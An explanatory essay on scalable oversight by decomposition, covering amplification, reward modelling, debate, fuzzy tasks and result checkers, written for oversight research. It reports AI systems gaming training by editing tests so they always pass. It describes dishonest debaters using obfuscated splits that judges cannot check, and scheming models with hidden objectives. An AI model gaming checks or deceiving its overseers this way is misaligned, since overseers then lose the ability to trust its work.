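# When checking the parts does not check the whole: decomposition in AI oversight

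## How oversight by decomposition works and what it assumes

Decomposition-based oversight is a family of methods for judging an AI system's work when that work is too long or too difficult for anyone to check directly. The overseer splits the work into parts, checks those that are small enough, and infers from them whether the whole is right. These methods belong to scalable oversight, which is research on how to supervise AI systems when people can no longer follow their work unaided.

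Developers need such judgements during training, because a system learns to produce whatever earns approval, and again afterwards, when someone must decide whether to rely on its output. Some work can be checked automatically, for example by comparing a numerical answer with a known one or by running software tests. Even these checks can mislead. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems often cheat in slightly misconfigured training environments, for example by editing the tests so that they always pass. Most other work has no automatic check.

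In a case close to the one Li and colleagues use, an AI agent receives a question and some data, and returns an 80-page report with several thousand lines of code. The report concludes that a free school meals programme raised attendance. The judge, a trusted person who has to accept or reject the report, has one afternoon. She can read the summary and see that the code runs, but she cannot retrace every choice the agent made. The report must also meet requirements that nobody wrote down. For instance, the agent should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build the report around the most surprising one.

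### A small tree

One way to break up the report's conclusion looks like this.

```
The programme raised attendance            [all must be true]
├─ 1  The data cover the schools named                  leaf
├─ 2  The code makes the comparison described
│     │                                    [all must be true]
│     ├─ 2a  Merging the files loses no school          leaf
│     └─ 2b  The averaging loop reaches the last month  leaf
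└─ 3  The statistical model suits such data
      │                                   [most must be true]
      ├─ 3a  Study A is correct and supports the model  leaf
      ├─ 3b  Study B is correct and supports the model  leaf
      └─ 3c  Study C is correct and supports the model  leaf
```

Each division is a split, each piece is a part, and a part that nobody splits further is a leaf, which the judge rules on directly. The combination rule, in square brackets, turns the answers to the parts into an answer to the whole. Leaf 2b concerns a common kind of bug. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) gives the example of a loop that stops one element early, so that the average of 1, 2 and 3 comes out as 1.5. That paper's method splits a claim only into sub-claims that are each necessary and together sufficient, so "all must be true" is the right rule for them. Part 3 follows Li and colleagues,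 whose judge accepts a modelling assumption if a majority of correct published papers support it. One false leaf under part 2 is enough to reject the conclusion, but part 3 still holds if one of its three leaves is false.

In Li and colleagues' formal definition, the combination rule takes a claim x, the parts y₁ to y_q, and a yes-or-no answer to each part, z₁ to z_q. If every zᵢ is the right answer to yᵢ, the rule must return the right answer to x. It may refuse a split, even a valid one, if its validity is too hard to verify. The definition guarantees nothing when some zᵢ is wrong, and much of the difficulty with these methods comes from that case.

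A tree with d levels and q parts at every split has q^d leaves, so ten parts and six levels give a million leaves. Three proposals from 2018 use different methods to avoid having a person look at every leaf.

### Iterated amplification

The intuition comes from a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition* by Ought, a research organisation that set out to apply machine learning to deliberation. A person has 15 minutes to answer a hard question, with help from 100 equally capable assistants. Each assistant also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that the person gets the answer at once. If each assistant also has 100 assistants, the second layer has 10,000 people in it, and still nobody thinks for more than 15 minutes.

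Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a way of training a model, with copies of the model in the place of the assistants. Four processes run side by side:

1. A person takes a question, puts a sub-question to the current model, reads the reply, asks another, and after a fixed number of these writes an answer to the original question.
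2. A second model learns to imitate the person's decisions, meaning which sub-questions to ask and how to use the replies.
3. This imitator, calling on copies of the main model, answers many more questions than the person had time for.
4. The main model learns to give those answers in a single step.

At first the main model's replies are random, so it can learn only what the person can answer alone. Those answers then help the person answer slightly harder questions, and the model gradually learns to answer those too. In the school meals case, the judge might ask one copy about the merged files and another about the averaging loop, then draw the conclusion herself. She need not follow a formula. Christiano and colleagues discuss comparing two public transit designs, which requires value judgements to weigh usefulness against cost and risk. They hope the model will learn those judgements from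 the way the person combines the answers.

A model trained this way learned to solve five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points, almost as fast as one given ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, where ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and by the paper's own account the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks. The results are therefore evidence that a model can learn from good splits once somebody supplies them.

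### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, split up the evaluation of the work. A reward model learns from human feedback to predict how a person would rate an output, and developers then train an agent to produce outputs that the model rates highly. This stops working once people cannot rate the output, so they propose training a sequence of agents. People train a first agent, A₁, on tasks they can rate unaided, then use A₁ to help them rate A₂, and continue using each agent to help evaluate the next.

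In one example from Leike and colleagues, helper agents review a research paper, checking whether the experiments ran correctly, whether the text reflects the results and whether the finding is new. A person then uses these reviews to rate the paper. The scheme assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede that this fails for bare yes-or-no answers, but they expect it to hold again once the user also asks for an explanation. Each helper's task must also be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate, or the scheme can't build up from easier tasks to harder ones.

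### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each state an answer to a question. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. The paper treats whether that claim holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

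A debate follows a single branch of the tree. Suppose Alice defends the school meals report, and the averaging loop does skip the last month. Bob disputes part 2, Alice splits it, Bob picks 2b, and the judge reads four lines of code without anyone opening the published studies. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described one debater as holding the whole tree while the other moves through it looking for a leaf with a flaw. If Bob attacks the weakest point he can find and the judge still sides with Alice, that one branch is evidence for all the others, though the strength of the evidence depends on how well Bob chose.

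The only experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters, one honest and one dishonest, took turns choosing them. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, which made the judge's task much easier than judging an argument. According to Li and colleagues, later experiments with language models give some evidence that debate helps certain limited judges.

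### The PSPACE result

The theoretical case for debate replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. On its own, such a judge can decide the problems in the class P. If an AI system proposes a solution and the judge checks it, the judge can also decide problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found. Further rounds between two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, extend the pattern: Alice has a move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another move, and so on until the judge gives a verdict.

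Irving and colleagues proved that with ideal play and a polynomial number of moves, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include perfect play in turn-limited Go and simulations that run for exponentially many steps.

The worked example is counting primes. Alice states how many primes there are among numbers of up to n binary digits, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false. Bob names a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and after about n rounds a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. For n = 200, the range holds about 10⁶⁰ numbers, but the judge only has to add and subtract some counts and test one number for primality.

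The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the same example, the fastest counting method the paper cites takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10³⁰ for n = 200, so a real Alice could not state the true total and a real Bob would have no evident way to tell which half is false. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies only, and they list the error-free judge and the unlimited debaters among the simplifications that later theory should remove. Researchers have since designed debate rules for debaters with limited computing power, under further conditions.

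In this theory, completeness is the guarantee that an honest side with a correct answer can win. Soundness is the guarantee that a wrong answer loses, or at least gains its defender nothing, no matter what the defender does.

### Four abilities, and who needs them

These schemes require somebody to be able to do each of four things: answer a part, check an answer to it, find a good split, and locate the flawed part. These can differ greatly in difficulty, as they do when the task is to count the primes up to a large n. Finding the split is trivial, since it only means cutting the range in half, and checking a leaf is also easy. But answering a part, such as how many primes lie in the upper half, is hopeless, and locating the false count looks no easier.

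In the school meals report, by contrast, most of the leaf questions take an hour to answer or check, but someone has to think to ask whether a school was lost when the files were merged. The three methods also assign the work differently.

| | Answers the parts | Checks the answers | Finds the split | Locates a flawed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Copies of the model | The person, while combining them | The person | The person, if the answers clash |
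| Recursive reward modelling | Helper agents | The user | The user, or a helper agent | The user and the helpers |
| Debate | The debater defending the answer | The judge, at one leaf | The debater defending the answer | The opposing debater |

The column on splits matters most for factored cognition, Ought's name for breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. The factored cognition hypothesis is that difficult questions in general can be handled this way. A reader commenting on the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* separates two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, a human can answer any question either directly or by splitting it into sub-questions and correctly combining their answers. The weak version requires only that every correct answer has some tree of sub-questions and answers in which a human can verify each leaf and each step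 from the parts to the whole, and that the human never approves a wrong answer based on correct parts.

The strong version of the assumption requires that the system can find a checkable tree, while the weak version requires only that one exists. An unproved theorem may have a proof that a patient reader could check line by line, but this is no help until somebody writes it down. Iterated amplification needs the strong version because its training signal comes from splits that a person makes. Debate needs only the weak version, plus debaters powerful enough to find the tree. The two versions would be equivalent if a person could search through every possible tree. The comment allows for this, depending on how one counts the computing budget, but for large trees the objection seems to give that budget too little weight. Irving and colleagues saw an advantage for debate here, since it can work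 even when no human could come up with the right sub-question. They added that amplification would gain the same advantage if developers trained the model that asks questions as an adversary of the one that answers them.

### What has to hold

Whichever method the overseer picks, the judge must be able to rule correctly on the parts that reach her. She may be able to do this without understanding every term. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long that ends in one small inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints", which a judge might verify by its logical form without knowing either term, though they expect readers to feel uneasy about that. In fact-checking, *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims improved results significantly when the checker had evidence matched to each sub-claim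 and reliable verdicts on the sub-claims. When the evidence was for the claim as a whole, or the verdicts were noisy, the gains shrank and sometimes became losses. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that splitting also divides the available effort, so every local check has to succeed with only a share of the total effort budget.

The parts must also imply the whole. Every leaf in the school meals tree could be true while the conclusion is a chance result found by searching through subgroups, because no leaf covers that possibility. Leike and colleagues warn that a split has to be exhaustive, since a new agent may push any neglected aspect of the work in an arbitrary direction. They suggest having one agent propose the split and another look for omissions. *Eureka* (2026) states the requirement as a theorem. If every leaf check is sound and accepts, and a separate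 check at every split confirms that the parts together satisfy what their parent requires, then the whole is correct, by induction from the leaves upwards. The theorem does not guarantee that the checks will accept all good work.

Checks are sometimes wrong, so either the errors must be few enough for the combination rule to tolerate or someone must be able to find them. In the toy experiments of Christiano and colleagues, accuracy fell slightly with each added level, because one correct answer at a higher level required several correct answers below it. Leike and colleagues left open whether such errors build up from one agent to the next or whether training can dampen them. Debate depends on finding the error, so it is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, in which both sides may know that there is a flaw but neither can locate it with a feasible amount of effort.

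## When a part is harder to check than the whole

Splitting a question helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the question itself. A part covers less ground than the whole, but it isn't always easier to judge. For example, one short computation can settle a question that can also be validly split into parts nobody knows how to settle.

### Is 91 prime?

Fermat's little theorem gives a quick way to show that a number is not prime. If p is a prime that does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by p. To test 91, we can take a = 2 and find the remainder of 2⁹⁰ on division by 91. We can do this by repeated squaring, and the numbers stay small because we only need to keep the remainder at each step.

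| Power | 2² | 2⁴ | 2⁸ | 2¹⁶ | 2³² | 2⁶⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder on division by 91 | 4 | 16 | 74 | 16 | 74 | 16 |

Since 90 = 64 + 16 + 8 + 2, the remainder of 2⁹⁰ is the remainder of 16 × 16 × 74 × 4, which is 64. A prime would have left 1, so 91 is not prime. Nine multiplications prove this without producing a factor. (The test works in one direction only. The number 341 also leaves 1, although it equals 11 × 31.)

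Suppose an AI system claims that 91 is prime. Any composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and the square root of 91 is about 9.5, so the system can defend its claim in three parts.

```
91 is prime                  [all must be true]
├─ No factor in 2–3
├─ No factor in 4–6
└─ No factor in 7–9
```

The split is valid because 91 would be prime if all three parts were true. Two of them are true. A judge who has done the Fermat computation knows that at least one part is false, but she cannot tell which from the remainder of 64. To refute the claim through this tree, she has to find the divisor 7.

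Factoring 91 takes a few seconds. RSA-2048 is a number with 2,048 binary digits, published as a factoring challenge. The Fermat test needs a few thousand multiplications for a number this size, which a laptop does almost at once. Trying every possible factor up to the square root would take about 10³⁰⁸ divisions. Better methods exist, but nobody knows an efficient one.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a debate over whether this number has any prime factors. The honest debater cites a primality test and a proof that the test is always right when it calls a number composite. The dishonest debater picks a number X and splits his claim into two parts, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. He chooses X so that a factor seems about as likely on one side as on the other. The honest debater can only reply that one of the two parts must be wrong.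 If she could reliably tell which, for any X, she could find a factor by repeated halving in about a thousand answers. Deciding which part is wrong is therefore as hard as factoring the number, even though the original question is easy to settle with the primality test.

The leaves of this tree are also easy to check, since each is only a question of whether one number divides another. A judge who looked at a few of them would see nothing wrong.

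Barnes and Christiano do not believe this example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking a primality proof is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is decent evidence that it has none, while failing to find a factor is hardly evidence that none exists. The judge could learn to distrust arguments of the dishonest kind. A reader of the post asked why the judge can't verify every step of the honest argument, and for a primality test she probably can. Barnes and Christiano are more worried about practical cases where the two kinds of argument look alike, and they point out that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years. A dishonest debater can also deliberately choose hard parts.

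Iterated amplification has the same weakness, even though it involves no opponent. As a reply beneath the post explains, the person may split a question into sub-questions, some of which the model cannot answer. The tree then gives a wrong answer, and it isn't always possible to distinguish that tree from a good one without unpacking all of it.

### When the expert's reason is short and the explanation is long

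The factoring example at least has a short proof. Experts often have good reason to be confident without such a proof. Barnes and Christiano think there are far more situations where experts can justifiably be 90% confident than situations where they could, in a reasonable time, write an argument for that confidence whose every step a layperson can verify.

One cause is that experts think in compact concepts. A statistician reading the school meals report might notice that it treats 12,000 pupils as independent observations, although the programme covered only 40 schools. She can name the problem in one word, "clustering". The judge may first need to learn what a standard error is, why pupils at the same school tend to be absent on the same days, and how much this widens the uncertainty. Each of these becomes a separate part of the decomposition and has to be divided further.

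The statistician can at least spell out that chain. She might instead say that the effect is implausibly large for a programme of this kind, because she has read a few hundred evaluations and this one looks wrong to her. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert's trust in a concept may rest on this sort of experience rather than on a logical argument from simpler principles.

Barnes and Christiano's own debates, in which people argued over physics questions, give some idea of how long the explanations become. They wanted judges who were careful but didn't know much physics, so they accepted people who answered all five questions in a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Two trees for honest answers had about 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree expanded. The largest disagreement at a leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and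 the judge often had to be at least 99% confident before she could side with the honest debater, a requirement Barnes and Christiano call probably unreasonable. In another tree, about icebergs, the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular node, because he had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it.

Whether such a part is harder than the whole depends on who is judging. The expert finds the original question easy and the subquestions at the bottom of the split awkward. A lay judge may be unable to judge either, in which case splitting the question hasn't helped.

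AI systems may have the same trouble explaining themselves. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe a debater that must predict the next word in a document. The model may rightly favour one word because of thousands of statistical patterns that it cannot explain. They suggest that debate training might reward the model for choosing a different word that is easier to defend. They expect this problem to matter in any field where pattern recognition outperforms explicit reasoning.

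### Parts that call for judgement

Informed people can disagree about a part even when it is short and uses no specialist concepts. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) calls a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus, but the paper focuses on those where human judgement is systematically flawed.

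Their main case is an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next AI model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Developers can't settle this by putting the model somewhere it could do serious harm and watching what happens, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on other models. One part of the assessment is therefore to judge how relevant a given experiment is to whether the next model is scheming. This question is short, but if the judge gets it wrong, any assessment that cites the experiment may be invalid.

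Even tasks that look clear-cut contain such judgements. When an AI agent tests another model for bad behaviour, it has to decide what behaviour to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model does. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight methods assume that a single person can give a clear and correct verdict on each part. But experts will probably still disagree about some parts of a fuzzy task.

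The data in *FindTheFlaws* show how often experts can disagree about individual sentences in an argument while agreeing on which answer is better. Recchia and colleagues had language models write arguments for opposite answers to 113 two-way questions in law, surgical medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Experts then marked every sentence that seemed illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously wrong. On 890 of 4,843 sentences, or 18%, only one expert marked a problem. The lead reviewers still consistently agreed that the official answer was better.

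These experts seem to have found it easier to agree about the whole than about individual sentences. The comparison is loose, because choosing between two answers leaves less room for disagreement than looking for any serious fault in a sentence, and because a second Lojban reviewer objected to 18 of the questions. Still, an overseer who plans to judge an argument sentence by sentence should expect even specialists to disagree on a fair number of sentences.

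### Which parts have to be easier

Bowkis and colleagues say that splitting up fuzzy work is still useful as long as each part is easier for people to judge correctly than the main task. They call it an open question how far this holds for the research tasks that matter to alignment.

The requirement about "each part" is sometimes too strict if taken literally. Suppose the judge of the school meals report cannot tell whether study B supports the statistical model, and finds that question harder than the report as a whole. Part 3 needs only a majority of the studies, so she doesn't need to resolve the question about B if studies A and C are correct and support the model. She also doesn't need to resolve it if she finds that the averaging loop stops a month early, because that error alone is enough to reject the conclusion.

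Accepting a claim is more demanding than rejecting one. If a claim is true only when all its parts are, she has to judge every part before approving it, so a single part that is too hard for her blocks approval or turns it into a guess. To reject a false claim, she only has to recognise one false part. The condition therefore applies to every part if such a claim is true and to at least one of the false parts if it is false, and she doesn't know beforehand which is the case. If the only false part is the one she cannot judge, she may approve the claim with some confidence because she has checked everything else.

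Debate relaxes the condition for the judge, since she rules on one leaf and never sees most of the tree. Bowkis and colleagues mention that a flawed output might be exposed through a single part on which the rest depends. But the debaters still have to lead her to that part, so they must be able to judge the parts she skips, and in the RSA-2048 example they can't.

### How much easier they have to be

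A part can be easier to check than the whole and still not be easy enough, because the judge can now make a mistake on any of several parts. The clearest practical evidence on this comes from database queries.

Zhang, Roy and Yang (2026), in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, consider someone who asks a database question in plain English and receives an AI-written query, with no correct query to compare it with. Their method splits the query into smaller blocks that together do exactly what the original does, including its mistakes. Each block comes with its own sub-question and a description of its inputs.

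In one example, a query is supposed to find orders whose quantity is less than 20% of the average for the same product, but it compares every order with 20% of the average across all products. The query looks sensible as a whole. After it is split into blocks, the mistake is easy to see, because the block that is supposed to return the threshold for a given product takes no product as an input.

Twenty students who knew the query language each judged one whole query and one query split into blocks, under supervision and without AI or internet access. They caught 36% of the errors in whole queries and 91% in split ones, with no false rejections. They located the error in nine out of ten rejections. The effect is large, but the numbers are small. The percentages are consistent with catching four of eleven errors in whole queries and ten of eleven in split ones. Besides the smaller size of each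 block, the sub-questions and descriptions that came with the blocks may have helped.

To decide where to cut, Zhang and colleagues use a rule that turns the vague idea of "easier" into an inequality. Let F(b) be the chance that the judge rules correctly on block b, and let μ be the price of one extra judgement. Splitting b into b₁ and b₂ pays off exactly when

log F(b₁) + log F(b₂) − log F(b) > μ.

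If extra judgements carry no penalty, μ is zero and splitting helps only when F(b₁) × F(b₂) exceeds F(b). Suppose a judge is right about the whole 70% of the time and about each part 80% of the time. Each part is easier than the whole, but she gets both right only 64% of the time, so the split makes things worse. If she is right about each part 90% of the time, she gets both right 81% of the time and the split helps.

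A product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor, so by this rule a split is less reliable than checking the whole if even one part is harder than the whole. The rule is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that mistakes on different parts are independent and leaves out cases where the judge reaches the right verdict despite a mistake, such as when she misses one of two errors but rejects the query because of the other. It fits best when the query is correct and she has to clear every block.

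*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* models the same trade-off as a series of checks on one claim. Let c be the lowest chance that the person carries out a check correctly, and let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. Allowing for her errors, a false claim passes each check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). Difficult checks have a low c, so each pass is weaker evidence that the claim is true, and each check gives a true claim another chance to fail through her mistake.

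The paper's example is a randomised test of whether someone has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly. Suppose each test catches a wrong result half the time, the reviewer accepts after five passes, and the AI system always supplies what she asks for. The bounds are then as follows.

| Chance that she carries out each test correctly | A wrong result passes all five | A right result passes all five |
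|---|---|---|
| 100% | at most 3% | 100% |
| 95% | at most 4% | at least 77% |
| 80% | at most 8% | at least 33% |

When people get a check right 80% of the time, the guarantee for a right result is already poor, even though most people would call such a check fairly easy. Under the workloads that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* assumes, five small tests meet its targets for both kinds of error, but doing the full multiplication with the same total effort does not. No people took part, so whether real reviewers behave this way is untested.

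### Parts and wholes with AI judges

Experiments with AI judges are larger, and their results are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues also tried their method on 305 database questions with three language models as judges. The models caught 7.0 to 16.9 percentage points more of the errors when they judged blocks instead of whole queries, and over 90% of their rejections were justified. The best block size differed between models. The students' preferences also differed, with some preferring small blocks and the more skilled ones preferring larger blocks.

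In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) kept the list of criteria fixed and varied how many an AI judge had to rule on in one call. In one test, experts had graded an attempted replication of a research paper against 116 criteria. When Claude Opus 4.8 ruled on all 116 in one call, its agreement with the experts was 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dividing the criteria among several calls raised this to 0.79. Giving the single call as large a budget as all the separate calls combined did not help.

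The gain disappeared when each criterion was easy to check. A single judge could assess 64 software patches together without getting worse, because it could check each one by reading it. For clinical trials with 22 questions each, dividing the questions helped the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 but not the two stronger models. Checking one criterion at a time wasn't always best. In one comparison on the replication data, groups of 32 criteria scored 0.86 and single criteria scored 0.73.

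Akinwande and colleagues' results suggest that the difficulty of a part depends on how much else the judge has to decide at the same time. The results do not show whether a judge does better on a whole or on its parts, because the study compared different ways of collecting the same verdicts.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) made a closer comparison, with mixed results. AI judges classified answers as fully, partly or not at all supported by a reference text. Some judges listed the answer's claims and checked each one, while others assessed the answer as a whole using written criteria. On one dataset, the partly supported answers left out half of the reference's content, and the whole-answer judges were 7.25 to 15.5 points more accurate. The claims in those answers were easy to check and mostly true, but none of them corresponded to the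 missing content. On another dataset, the wrong answers contradicted the reference, and checking claim by claim did as well as judging the whole answer, or better.

The labels in that comparison came from a mechanical procedure that treated any missing content as a fault. The author also labelled 60 examples by hand, using a looser standard of completeness. The claim-by-claim judges did better on these examples, although they had lost on the same kind of data under the mechanical labels.

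Scoring can also make a checker look better on wholes than it is. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests how well AI systems check solutions to advanced mathematics problems. It works out a checker's verdict on a solution from the checker's verdicts on the steps, and calls this more forgiving than scoring each step. A checker that rejects a solution because of step 3, when the mistake is in step 7, is wrong about two steps but right about the whole. A higher score on wholes is therefore weak evidence that the parts are harder to judge.

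### What to do with a part that is too hard

The overseer can split the part again, split the whole differently, check the whole directly or withhold approval.

Splitting again works if the parts get easier to check at each level. This happens with 91, where the claim "no factor in 7–9" splits into three divisions, and dividing by 7 leaves no remainder. But with RSA-2048, the number of ranges to search grows as fast as each range shrinks, and nobody can tell which range contains a factor.

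*Maestro*, a system in which AI agents write formal mathematical proofs, has a safeguard against splits of this sort. A separate judge reviews the plan before other agents start proving the intermediate results. *Maestro* (2026) says the judge checks, among other things, that these results divide the difficulty "instead of moving it elsewhere". The judge's instructions allow a hard part to remain if the split has gained something, for instance by reducing the problem to a strictly smaller case.

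The same mistake can happen when parts are fuzzy. To judge whether an experiment is relevant to the next model, an overseer could split the question into whether the tested model is similar in size, whether it had similar training, and whether any remaining differences matter. The overseer can answer the first two from records. The third restates the original question and may be no easier to answer.

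The overseer might do better to split the whole differently. The primality test, for example, splits the question about RSA-2048 into a long calculation and a theorem. In the comparison of AI judges, Zhang also had some judges split the reference text instead of the answer and check whether the answer covered each item. On the dataset of incomplete answers, this was 12.5 to 21.25 points more accurate than judging the answer as a whole.

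A method can also require the AI system to find a good split. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) propose debate rules under which the side defending a claim needs only one split whose parts are solvable and for which small errors about the parts don't change the answer to the whole. The number of bad splits doesn't matter, because a debater that uses them loses on average, and training should teach it to look for the good one.

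The judge's side can also be selective about which splits it accepts. Li and colleagues' combination rule may reject even a valid split, but they think it is still useful if it accepts most of the obviously valid ones.

Another possibility is to change what the judge looks at. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports experiments in which people judged critiques of a piece of work, and then critiques of those critiques. It suggests that this makes the task more manageable because attention moves from specific details to general principles of evaluation. That might suit a fuzzy part better than dividing it further, though the judge then depends on the critics to notice the details that matter.

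Sometimes the overseer should not split a task at all. *Maestro Order* (2026), a design for coordinating several AI models, splits a task only if the parts are independent or clearly ordered and someone can verify each of them. Otherwise one model does the whole task and the system verifies the result. The reasoning is that splitting a task into parts nobody can check adds places for errors but no way to notice them. This design principle has no experiment behind it, but it agrees with the inequality for database queries, where cutting a block that a judge can already handle comfortably only adds judgements. However, overseers mostly turn to splitting when they have no good way to check the whole directly. The Fermat test settles whether RSA-2048 is prime, but no comparable test exists for whether a model is scheming.

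If none of this works, the overseer can refuse to approve the claim without declaring it false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose rules under which even a true claim is refused if every split that the defending side can find efficiently is too sensitive to small errors. They accept losing some true claims because they can't distinguish true claims from false ones with their method when the argument has that form.

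The consequences of a refusal depend on the decision. The judge of the school meals report can send it back and ask for evidence she can assess, which delays the programme's evaluation by a few weeks. A developer who cannot judge whether a key experiment is relevant may have to hold back a model that is in fact safe. Bowkis and colleagues emphasise the opposite mistake, accepting a system that is not safe, because an over-optimistic assessment could put a misaligned system into use before anyone finds the error.

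## Checking the result, the steps or both

An overseer who finds the steps harder to judge than the answer can test the answer instead. The Fermat test did this for the claim that 91 is prime. Similar tests exist for some tasks that take an enormous number of steps, and they work no matter how the system reached its answer.

### Testing a matrix product

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the standard method takes about n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the result is a sum of n products of two numbers. Each step is easy to check, but checking all of them is as much work as doing the calculation again.

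Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quicker test in 1977. Suppose an AI system multiplies A by B and returns C.

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  51 |
```

The last entry of C should be 50, but the overseer doesn't know that. She picks a column r of random zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. If C is the true product, the two columns agree for every r. In this example, r has only four possible values.

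| r | B × r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

A wrong product of any size passes a round with probability at most 1/2. Suppose C has a wrong entry in column j, and fix every entry of r except the jth. Changing the jth entry from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides, in the row containing the wrong entry, by exactly the size of the error. The gap therefore can't be zero for both values, so at least one of them reveals the error. After k rounds, each with a fresh random column r, a wrong product has passed every round with probability at most 1/2ᵏ, while a correct product always passes.

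Each round multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, that is 3 million, compared with a billion for the full calculation. Twenty rounds take 60 million and let a wrong product through less than once in a million times. (For 2 × 2 matrices the test is actually slower than recomputing.)

The overseer has to choose r after the system has committed to its answer, because a system that knew r would be (1, 0) could write anything in the second column of C.

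### Other results that are easy to confirm

Sorting a million names takes about 20 million comparisons, but checking that a list is in order takes just under a million, one for each neighbouring pair. The overseer must also check that the sorted list contains the same names as the original, since a list with one name repeated a million times would also be in order. The system can help by giving each name's position in the original list, so that she can look it up and tick off each position once. The gap between finding an answer and checking it is even larger for factoring, since anyone can check two claimed factors of RSA-2048 with a single multiplication.

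A system can often supply evidence of this kind along with its answer. Suppose someone asks whether a group of people can be split into two teams with no pair of enemies on the same team. If the answer is yes, the system can prove it by listing the two teams. If the answer is no, the system can point to an odd number of people in a ring, each an enemy of the next. The teams would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of people. The overseer can check either answer without following the search that produced it, although she needs to understand why an odd ring makes the split impossible.

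### Program checkers

The computer scientist Manuel Blum proposed a general version of this idea, which Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, developed. A program checker tests whether a program has given the right answer on a particular input. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Blum's definition. For a confidence level k chosen by the user, the checker has to meet two conditions:

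- If the program is right on every input, the checker outputs "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If the program is wrong on the input in question, the checker outputs "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

The definition does not specify a verdict when the program is right on this input but wrong on others. It also allows a useless checker that runs a correct program and compares the answers. Kompella and Adleman therefore require a good checker to take much less time than any program that solves the problem, not counting the time the checked program takes to run when the checker calls it.

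Those questions make checkers more powerful than a single test of the output. The checker can run the program on other inputs and see whether the answers are consistent. Kompella and Adleman built such a checker for the calculation behind the Fermat test, which finds the remainder when a large power is divided by another number. Their checker relies on the rule that aᵇ × aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ.

Suppose a program wrongly gives 74 as the remainder when 2⁹⁰ is divided by 91. The checker picks an exponent at random, say 10, and asks for the remainders of 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰. The program answers 23 and 16, which are both right. Since 2⁹⁰ × 2¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰, 74 × 23 should also leave 16, but it leaves 64, so at least one of the three answers is wrong. The true remainder for 2⁹⁰ is 64, and 64 × 23 does leave 16.

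This check alone is easy to fool. A program that always answers 1 would pass, because 1 × 1 = 1. The checker therefore first establishes that the program is right for most exponents. It tests the smallest ones directly, uses them to test exponents twice as long, and continues upwards. Each long exponent splits into two halves of a length the checker has already tested. For short exponents this is more work than doing the calculation, but the number of multiplications grows only with the logarithm of the exponent's length.

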